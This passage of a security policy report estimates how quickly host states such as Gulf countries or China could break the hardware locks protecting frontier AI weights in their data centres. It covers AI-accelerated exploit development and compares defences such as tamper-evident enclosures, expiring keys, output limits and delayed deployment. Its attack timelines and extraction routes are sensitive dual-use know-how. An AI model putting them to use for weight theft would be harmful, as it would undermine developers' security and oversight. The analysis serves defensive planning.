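A failed attempt might destroy the key or the weights. Suppose a model is spread across six chips in one server, the host has to read each chip separately, and half of all attempts ruin the chip. The host then has less than a 2% chance of reading all six without a failure. But a large data centre runs the same model on many servers. If they all divide it in the same way, the host can collect the parts from different servers. It would need 12 attempts on average and would ruin six chips. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, it would need about 60 and would ruin 54.

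At the replacement rates recorded on the Delta supercomputer, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose between 90 and 205 every three months. The developer might not notice six extra failures, or even 54 if nobody examined the dead cards. The risk of destroying a key therefore protects the weights much better in a small deployment, where every lost chip is easy to notice, than in the very large ones planned for the Gulf.

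### Would the host risk its supply of chips?

If a theft were discovered, a Gulf host could lose its access to American hardware, and it has no substitute of similar quality. Hancock (2026) says in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the region has placed a huge bet on NVIDIA. When the first deals were announced, SemiAnalysis expected them to deepen Gulf states' reliance on American hardware and software if Washington enforced tight security. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives the United States an early opportunity to refuse renewal.

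The threat deters the host only if the theft is likely to be discovered. RAND says that most of the persistent intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose the host would lose five times as much from losing its chip supply as it would gain from the weights. With a 10% chance of discovery, its expected loss is only half its gain. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 20% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

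The United States might also hesitate to carry out the threat. The export rule describes the Emirates as a military partner against Iran and an investor of more than $1 trillion in the American economy, and American companies own some of the hardware that a cut-off would strand. A host could reasonably expect a quiet settlement after an ambiguous incident.

China has less to lose from a halt in chip sales. NVIDIA has already stopped its licensed shipments, and Beijing has been restricting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. A threat to stop sales would not deter China when they have already stopped, but a promise to resume them might have some influence, since Chinese companies' purchases show that they still want the chips. Under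 an international agreement, the agreement's collapse would probably be the more serious penalty.

### What a host with good models would gain

China's best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If China finished stealing a released model a month after its release, it would therefore gain roughly six months. That is a modest reward for an operation that might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and wreck an agreement. The Emirates would not gain much more, because anyone can download the leading Chinese models. For released models, this small gain may be the best reason to think a host would not attack the lock, and it applies even if the lock is weak.

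It is much less reassuring for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because the research results would remain useful after the weights were out of date. Both hosts would face limits in using such a model. The Emirates are acquiring the computing power but have a smaller research workforce, while China has the researchers but is short of chips. A partnership between two such hosts would remove both limits and shorten D.

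A model can also be worth stealing for a single skill, such as building exploits, if the host lags further behind in that skill than it does on average. If a rival's government or army uses the model, the host might want the weights to look for weaknesses in it, no matter how good its own models are.

### Estimated times for each host

The times in this table are estimates based on judgment. D starts when a new generation of chips goes on sale, and E starts when the model reaches the host's building.

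| Host and lock | D | E in secret | E after open seizure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either host, if the key passes through a processor with a published, unfixed break | 0–3 months | Days to 4 weeks | Unclear, because the key service would stop answering | Medium |
| Gulf state alone, hardware with no published break | 18 months to 4 years | 2–8 weeks | 1–4 weeks, if the machines stay up | Low |
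| Gulf state with help from a state that makes chips | 6–18 months | 1–6 weeks | Days to 2 weeks | Low |
| China, or a host with similar industry | 6–18 months | 1–4 weeks | Days to 2 weeks | Low |

The estimate of 6–18 months is the same as for a top-priority operation by a foreign state, and it is based on the same past attacks on security chips and server processors. Both kinds of state do the research in their own laboratories, so owning the building does little to shorten that work. The range for a Gulf state is longer because it includes time to recruit a team, and it is the most speculative number in the table.

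The estimates of E start from the published attacks on server memory, which take less than an hour to repeat, and add time for arranging access and adapting the method to the developer's machines. Nobody has timed these steps on a frontier model. If the method requires opening every chip that holds part of the model, and most attempts fail, E could be several times longer than estimated.

These ranges imply that a model arriving on well-studied chips would still have 85% to 96% of its value by the time a host with China's resources secretly obtained it. A model arriving on the day the chips went on sale would have 4% to 34% left.

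## Does AI shorten the time needed to break the lock?

The estimates of D above come mostly from attacks that people worked out themselves before 2026. AI models can now do part of that work cheaply, but the time saved depends on the route of attack. Finding a flaw in firmware or in the key service is almost entirely a matter of reading code and testing guesses on a computer. Attacking the hardware also involves ordering parts, opening chips, waiting for a laboratory and getting into a building.

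Nobody appears to have published a test of an AI system against an accelerator's lock. The evidence comes from company networks, browsers and phones, which resemble some parts of the lock more than others.

### A hardened network for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Both OpenAI models in the title took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model first finished AISI's older, weakly defended range only in April, with three successes in ten attempts.

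Each model started with network access but no login. Its goal was to recover the stored password code of the research domain's chief administrator, and AISI had not planted a way in. The task resembles an attack on the administrator of a key service.

The test conditions helped the models. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and the machines lacked recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

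AISI had turned off Windows' virtualization-based security, the part of the network most like a trusted execution environment. This feature uses the processor to keep secrets from someone who already controls the operating system. The test is therefore good evidence about the software and accounts around a hardware lock, but provides very little evidence about the lock itself.

At $168 a run, a criminal gang's $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. But the gang could not get GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, so it would have to use an open model, which would be several months behind in cyber skills.

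### Real products

Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top class, "Elite".

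GPT-6 Astra reverse-engineered the software of an up-to-date mobile device and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. It also found a flaw in a widely used database that let it run its own code on the server. But it did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

An accelerator's protected mode probably belongs near the hardened end of that range, because its designers expected attacks from the machine's own operator. But outside researchers have examined NVIDIA's closed firmware much less than they have examined popular browsers, so it may still contain flaws that they would have caught in a browser.

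Closed firmware also gives less protection than it used to, because AI is good at working out what compiled code does. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while AISI thought a human expert might need about 12 hours. That is about 70 times faster, but a single task is not enough reason to divide a two-year estimate of D by 70.

### From a published fix to an exploit

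A vendor's repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive them. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how well an open model, GLM-5.3, could use these fixes to attack the browser. They report that it compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, took between 12 and 48 hours, and let a web page read a file from a visitor's computer.

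The researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a test environment, which averages about $17,000 for each of the six versions. The preparation corresponds to D and the repeat attacks to E, so later successes cost much less than the first.

Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced only two crude Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts costing $4,000, according to SC Media. An open model did much better within months, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome, on which the team spent about another $100,000.

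The delay between a fix and its installation could be longer for an accelerator than for a browser. Firefox and Chrome ship updates every week, whereas a data centre has to take machines out of service to update their firmware. The attacker would usually have to compare compiled versions, since GPU firmware is not open source. Ament and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos has done this with Windows updates, but they have not tested whether open models can. If a developer refuses keys to chips with old firmware on the day a fix is released, it may lock out much of its own fleet.

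### How fast the skill is growing

AISI measures offensive skill by how long its test tasks would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

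The measurements behind this trend have two limitations. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so the newest models are at the limit of what the suite can measure. AISI also capped the amount of text each model could process, which made results comparable but understated what the models could do.

A separate study by Lyptus Research, with 291 tasks and ten professional experts, found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* adds that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours with a 50% success rate. With five times the token budget, it could do the same for tasks that take 10.5 hours.

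Breaking a lock takes much longer. Tarnovsky spent six months on a security chip, or about 1,000 working hours. The length of job a model can complete, 10.5 hours in early 2026, would have to double between six and seven times to reach that, which would take roughly two and a half to three years at either group's rate. That estimate ignores the laboratory work, which would lengthen it, and the recent jump above the trend, which would shorten it. It also assumes that the model works alone, but an expert could already save months by giving a model the code analysis and doing the rest.

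Costs are falling even faster in at least one case. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the cost of finding one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine fell from $43 in July 2026 to $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing and chose the example. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack.

### Measurements and laboratory work

An attacker who records a chip's power use or radio emissions has to extract secret values from noisy recordings. Researchers have used neural networks for this since the 2010s, so this gain predates current models. Current models could write and tune the analysis for someone without specialist training, which might help a criminal gang more than a state.

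AI cannot make the recordings faster, and in the BarraCUDA attack recording took much longer than preparing the data. Faster analysis also does not reduce the number of recordings a deep network requires. A better method might, and AI could help someone find one, but there is no sign of that yet.

AI could also help open a chip by aligning thousands of microscope images, tracing the wiring and guessing which block handles keys. But somebody still has to remove each layer without ruining it, wait for time on the microscope and buy more chips when a sample breaks. Li's estimate of three to six months for a simple chip combines all these steps, so we can't tell from it how much of that time AI could save.

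Physical access is the least affected, because someone still has to reach the machine whether people or AI developed the attack.

### Do the cryptography results of late 2026 touch the lock?

A lock relies on cryptography for three jobs, and a weakness in one may leave the others intact. A developer would normally encrypt the weights using AES, a cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, with a 256-bit key. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD chips sign their attestations with ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Key services typically deliver the AES key using either RSA, with keys of at least 2,048 bits, or an elliptic-curve exchange.

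The lattice results don't directly affect any of these. In November 2026 Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the leading replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. Running the algorithm would require a large quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the group expects the attack to improve. The result matters more for future accelerators, whose designers may choose lattice signatures and then have to keep them for the chip's service life.

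Google DeepMind's work on 1024-bit RSA, which Digg reported the same month, also bears only indirectly on the lock. The lab found a way around older protections on digital signatures and a weakness that concerns factoring such keys in bulk. American standards stopped allowing new signatures with keys that short after 2013, but an attacker might still find such a key in a developer's older internal systems and use it to get closer to the key service.

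The undisclosed weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that American officials urged a faster switch to newer standards because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their findings. The officials' advice suggests a problem with RSA or elliptic curves, because the new standards replace those but keep AES, but this is a guess.

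If the weakness did allow practical forgery of elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker could compute a chip's signing key from its public certificate and forge attestations for every vendor's hardware without opening a machine. This would be the widest possible class break, and D would end for all vendors at once. Vendors might not be able to repair chips already sold, since some of the code that checks signatures is permanent. Nothing public indicates that the discoveries go this far.

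Ordinary mistakes in using sound cryptography remain the better-documented danger. TEE.fail exploited deterministic encryption, not a weakness in AES itself.

### Storing the file and waiting

An attacker who stores encrypted weights may be waiting for a quantum computer or a new mathematical method to decrypt them. Governments worry about the same tactic because a diplomatic cable may name an informant who is still alive in thirty years. Model weights lose value much faster. If their value halves every four months, they keep 1.6% of it after two years and about 0.003% after five.

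The encrypted weights are also the hardest part to open this way. The best known quantum attack on AES-256 would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps, far too many to be feasible. Delivery of the data key is weaker because a quantum computer could break RSA or an elliptic-curve exchange. The attacker would therefore need to have recorded that exchange as well as the file. Changing the key afterwards would not help, because the attacker's copy still opens with the old one.

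The comparison with diplomatic secrets changes if the wait is short. Six months after release, the same weights would still have 35% of their value, so an attacker who expected an undisclosed weakness to become usable within months would have good reason to start recording the ciphertext now. Weights also keep their value during a long freeze on AI development, or if they give a model a dangerous biological skill that no openly released model has. In either case, storing the ciphertext is a serious threat even if the wait lasts years.

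### Defenders with the same tools

Chip vendors can run the same models on their own firmware, and they have the source code and circuit diagrams that attackers have to reconstruct. In a similar search of Firefox, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) describes a later search with a newer model, which also built 948 working exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel. Protected virtual machines usually run Linux, so fixing kernel flaws directly strengthens the lock.

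Frontier developers also have the advantage of getting the best models first. They can use a model to test their own key services months before releasing it, and attackers can't download an equally capable one until months after the release. A state with its own strong models would not be as far behind.

But the flaws that AI finds still have to be fixed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious, complex flaws. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved, and some passed the tests without fixing the cause. Skilled engineers still have to check the patches, and a vendor's firmware team is small compared with the number of people who might attack its product.

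Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders also cannot use AI as freely as attackers (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can let a model try things that might crash a machine, but a data-centre operator is less free to do so because customers are using its machines.

Searching for flaws in the silicon works best before the chip goes into production. Afterwards the vendor can only warn developers, who can then stop sending new models to that generation of chips. Defenders have a good chance of staying ahead of attackers on firmware and key services if they search continuously and install fixes within days. For chips already in data centres, AI probably helps attackers more than defenders.

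### Is D falling faster than models age?

AI shortens only the part of D that consists of work at a computer. If that part makes up a share f of the total and AI makes it s times faster, then:

new D = old D × (1 − f + f/s)

The table applies this to three routes that would each have taken 12 months without AI. The shares are judgments, and the tenfold speed-up is invented.

| Route | Share of work at a computer | D with a tenfold speed-up | D if that work took no time |
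|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in firmware or the key service | 90% | 2.3 months | 1.2 months |
| Device on the memory connection | 60% | 5.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Probing inside the chip | 30% | 8.8 months | 8.4 months |

Model lifetimes have changed much less. Epoch AI's estimates of the general open-weight lag have hardly changed, and the lag in cyber skills has fallen by about a third. D is therefore probably falling faster than model lifetimes for software attacks, and at a similar rate or more slowly for attacks that require opening the chip. Confidence is moderate for software attacks, because the evidence comes from browsers and office networks, and low for attacks that require opening the chip.

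Even if D, E and the value half-life all fell at the same rate, the defender would be worse off, because chips would stay in service just as long as before. In the earlier example of 15 models over sixty months, halving all three raises the thief's share from 47% to 64%. If E stays at one month because someone still has to enter the building, the share rises to 54%.

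## Which measures lengthen the break or limit what it yields?

AI is shortening the one-off break time, D, for software attacks, and a developer can do little to lengthen it on chips that another company designed and sold. The developer has more control over the extraction time, E, and which models it puts on exposed chips. The table applies several measures to the earlier example of 15 models over 60 months, with D at 12 months, E at one month and a value half-life of four months.

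| Change to the example | Thief's share of the models' value |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| Tamper-resistant chips add 12 months to D | 56% |
| E rises from one month to three | 51% |
| New chips every two years, each generation taking 12 months to break | 48% |
| Each model reaches the exposed chips three months after release | 43% |
| The key service stops sending new keys to the chips a year after the break | 22% |

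Cutting off compromised chips works best, but someone has to detect the break first. None of these measures stops an employee whose job requires reading the weights.

### Making the chip harder to break

A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds a chip, server or rack with a barrier that an attacker has to learn to get through before attacking anything inside. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four devices on the market with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. An accelerator is harder to enclose than a small security processor because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the barrier without leaving an opening for a probe.

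Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A developer could avoid the second wait by running its newest models only on the new chips.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more radical design called a secure weight module, which would store the weights and do all the computing behind one tamper-resistant barrier. It would have no operating system and accept only a narrow set of requests. The suggested target is a performance loss of less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

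Encrypting the memory beside the processor would close the largest gap in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips. The encryption would have to produce different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data, unlike the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploited. According to reporting quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, this would seriously slow servers with terabytes of memory. AMD advertises memory encryption for its newest accelerators, and both AMD and NVIDIA say their newest racks encrypt the links between chips. None of these measures would stop an attacker who gets the data key from the CPU or the key service.

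Link encryption reduces performance most where the weights are most valuable. Asad and Grunseid traced the entire 10–13% performance loss in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That loss affects the research machines that hold unreleased models, so developers have a stronger reason to leave link encryption off there.

Independent testing can find flaws while designers can still fix them, but it can also miss serious ones. Infineon's chips, for example, passed about eighty evaluations despite a serious weakness. Under the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, developers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host machine cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch mistakes but could easily miss an attack known only to a state's laboratory.

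Testing also needs to happen early, because once a chip is on sale, attackers can study it while the developer is still testing it. Testers need samples before the launch, and preferably access to the design before manufacturing begins.

### The SL5 Standard and government support

The SL5 draft, published in March 2026, concentrates on protections that developers cannot add at short notice, including shielded buildings, supplier checks, staff vetting, and accelerators that control access to their own memory. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

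The hardware part of that schedule is tight. If vendors had started work in March 2026, the redesigned chips would arrive between 2027 and 2030, based on the estimate of one to four years. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The draft is also of little use to a developer selling access to a model from a foreign data centre, because SL5 machines have no connection to outside networks.

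NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included the draft in a workshop on data-centre security, alongside a RAND standard for a lower security level and a framework from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found that the most widely used existing standards were not designed for AI training. For example, operators lack points where they can inspect traffic between accelerators. The standards also give too little protection to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, which a thief could also steal.

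In a proposal for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nevo argues that companies will not pay for enough security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. The proposal is for a government-led effort lasting two to three years, in which the government would share some anti-tamper technology it has withheld and pay for hardware research and test laboratories. The government would also build a small secure data centre for running finished models, where a model could be moved if it turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-size SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars.

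IFP's proposal also includes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. If these exercises covered accelerators, they could measure D for the GPU half of the lock, a measurement developers lack. But sharing anti-tamper technology is risky because foreign laboratories could buy the chips that contain it and study how it works.

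### Making each extraction slower

Each NVIDIA chip already has its own identity secret, but many machines can receive the same data key for a model. A developer could instead encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each server. A stolen key would then open only one copy, but one copy is enough for a thief. Unique keys lengthen E much more if each chip's key opens only the part of the model that chip holds.

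Suppose a developer splits a model across eight chips and an attacker needs a week to get the key from each. A small team working on one chip at a time would need eight weeks, while a state with eight teams would need one week. For the split to slow even the small team, the chips would also have to receive their keys directly, as in the stricter of the two designs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. In NVIDIA's current design, an attacker who breaks into the CPU's protected virtual machine can get the whole model there. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of Blackwell's performance, found another gap in B300 systems, where a customer's attestation does not cover the routing state of the switch that connects the GPUs.

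Splitting a model across more chips than necessary wastes hardware. Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 229 billion weights and found that four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight. Encryption overhead was about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. A developer who chose eight purely for security would use twice as many GPUs for about 6% more throughput.

#### Keys that expire

Keys that expire after a few days are mainly useful against a host state that openly seizes the building. The developer keeps the key service in another country, and each machine must prove its identity again before its key runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes similar licences for entire chips. Thousands of small circuits would each allow a set number of operations and then stop essential parts of the chip unless an outside authority renewed the licence. Ten thousand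 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not shut the chips down.

A Gulf state acting alone would need an estimated one to four weeks to extract the weights from seized machines, so a three-day key would probably expire first. It might not stop China, which might need only a few days after a seizure. It would do almost nothing against secret theft, because the key service would keep renewing the keys. Expiry also cannot protect a stolen copy of the ciphertext if the thief already has the data key. Petrie's licences lock the chip rather than the model, so stolen weights would still run on other chips.

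Developers can already require licence renewal through software. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that licences added to current chips through firmware are very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, though security cameras might help.

Renewing keys from abroad also conflicts with RAND's advice that the keys for the most dangerous models should never leave the trusted execution environment. Keeping a key there protects it from an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account, but the developer can no longer withhold it from a seized machine. Requiring both an internal key and a renewable external one could address both threats.

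Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every use of the key service. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This is practical for a model that runs continuously on a few machines, but awkward for a commercial service that starts new servers all day.

#### Erasing keys on tampering

Some enclosures delete their keys when someone breaks in. A fine conductive mesh in the wall changes its electrical properties when an attacker cuts it, and a battery keeps the sensors working if the attacker unplugs the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes filling the enclosure with radio waves and detecting the change in their reflections when someone opens it. The enclosure could also burn out the chip, so the attacker would lose hardware as well as time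 with each failed attempt.

False alarms would interrupt the service, and repairs would be difficult because technicians could not open the enclosure without setting off the alarm. At the replacement rate recorded for H100s on the Delta supercomputer, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would lose about three GPUs over five years. The builder could include a few spares, but pumps, cables and CPUs fail too. Vendors sell this kind of protection for small security processors, but there is no public sign of it on frontier accelerators. A sealed enclosure would stop most technicians, but not a remote attacker, who never opens it, or a state that has practised on enough copies.

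#### Limiting outgoing data

The SL5 draft proposes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area holding the weights, which would slow remote thieves. At 250 kilobits per second, sending out a terabyte would take about a year. A thief who compressed the weights from 8 bits each to 1.15 would need about 53 days. The limit would not slow a host that carried the data out on a drive. It would also be too low for a service that sends many customers images or video.

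### Repairing or abandoning broken chips

After a vendor patches a firmware flaw, the key service has to refuse machines without the patch. Operators may have little time to install it, since GLM-5.3 turned each Firefox patch into a working attack within two days.

If no repair is possible, the developer can stop sending new models' keys to that generation of chips. This requires only a change of policy, though it cannot recover models a thief has already extracted. The main cost is replacing the lost computing power. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about $206 million at the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour per chip, so a developer would probably want strong evidence of a break before paying that much. It could recover some of the cost by using the old chips for open models or its own ageing ones. A developer that already uses several vendors' chips could switch more easily.

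A developer that replaces chips on a fixed schedule doesn't have to wait for evidence of a break. A generation normally stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years, so a two-year schedule would require the developer to buy new chips earlier, possibly when they were scarce. Even on that schedule, an attacker who breaks each generation in 12 months gets almost half of the models' value.

### Sending new models to exposed sites later

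A developer can also keep its newest models out of a host state's territory until open models have nearly caught up. Suppose it waits three months after a model's release, and an open model matches that model four months after release. If the host already has a working break and needs one week to extract the weights, it will have them for about three weeks before the open model catches up.

| | No delay | Three-month delay |
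|---|---|---|
| Host obtains the weights | Week 1 | Week 14 |
| Free model catches up | Week 17 | Week 17 |
| Time with a model nobody can download | About 16 weeks | About 3 weeks |

The delay removes about four-fifths of the time in which the host gains anything extra from the theft. If extraction took four weeks, about two days would remain.

The host loses even more if the value of the weights depends on the size of their lead over free models. Suppose free models close the gap evenly over the four months. After three months, the lead is a quarter of its original size and will last for a quarter of the original time. One-sixteenth of the total advantage is left, and the week of extraction reduces that to about 4%. Without the three-month delay, the host would get 89%.

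These results depend heavily on the lag. If open models needed seven months to catch up, the same delay would still leave the host almost four months. A developer cannot know the lag in advance, but it could wait for a measured result instead of a fixed date. For example, it could send the model once the best open model came within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. For a model with unusual hacking or biology skills, the test should measure those skills.

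This measure needs no new hardware. While they waited, customers in the host state could use the model over the network from another country, unless their data had to stay in the host state. The local data centre would miss about a quarter of the year that a typical model is on sale, and the host might object if it had paid for the building to run the newest models. The delay does not prevent theft from the developer's own sites. Under a worldwide freeze on AI development, open models might never catch up, so the wait could last as long as the freeze.

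### Detecting an attempt in time

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the hands-on part of the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. The SL5 draft requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how securely the site stores its protected material. A quick response might interrupt a bribed technician, but if the host state is the attacker, the guards may work for it.

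Seals can show later that someone has opened a machine. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials, though they note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated. They think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without being detected. That would help enforce an agreement on how countries use their chips, because serious cheating would involve thousands of them. It would help less against someone stealing weights, who may need only a dozen.

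If a host opens 12 chips out of 100,000, an inspector who examines 1,000 at random has about an 11% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector would have to examine about 22,000 for a 95% chance.

Checking that every accelerator is still running is more promising. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a regular "all OK" signal, so that the developer can investigate any that stop sending it. At Delta's replacement rates, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have only one or two failures a day, few enough that the developer could have every failed accelerator returned and X-rayed. But a host with a stolen attestation key might be able to forge the signal, and tapping a server's memory need not damage the accelerator.

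To save the model under attack, the developer has to discover the tampering and cut off the keys before the extraction is complete. A host with China's resources would need an estimated one to four weeks to extract the model in secret, which is longer than after an open seizure but still gives the developer little time. A quarterly inspection would usually come too late for that model, but it could protect later ones. Suppose the host already has a working break and sets out to steal the 15 models one at a time. An inspection follows each theft, and the developer stops sending models once an inspection exposes the host. The host would then get two models on average if each inspection has a 50% chance of exposing it, and about eight if the chance is 10%.
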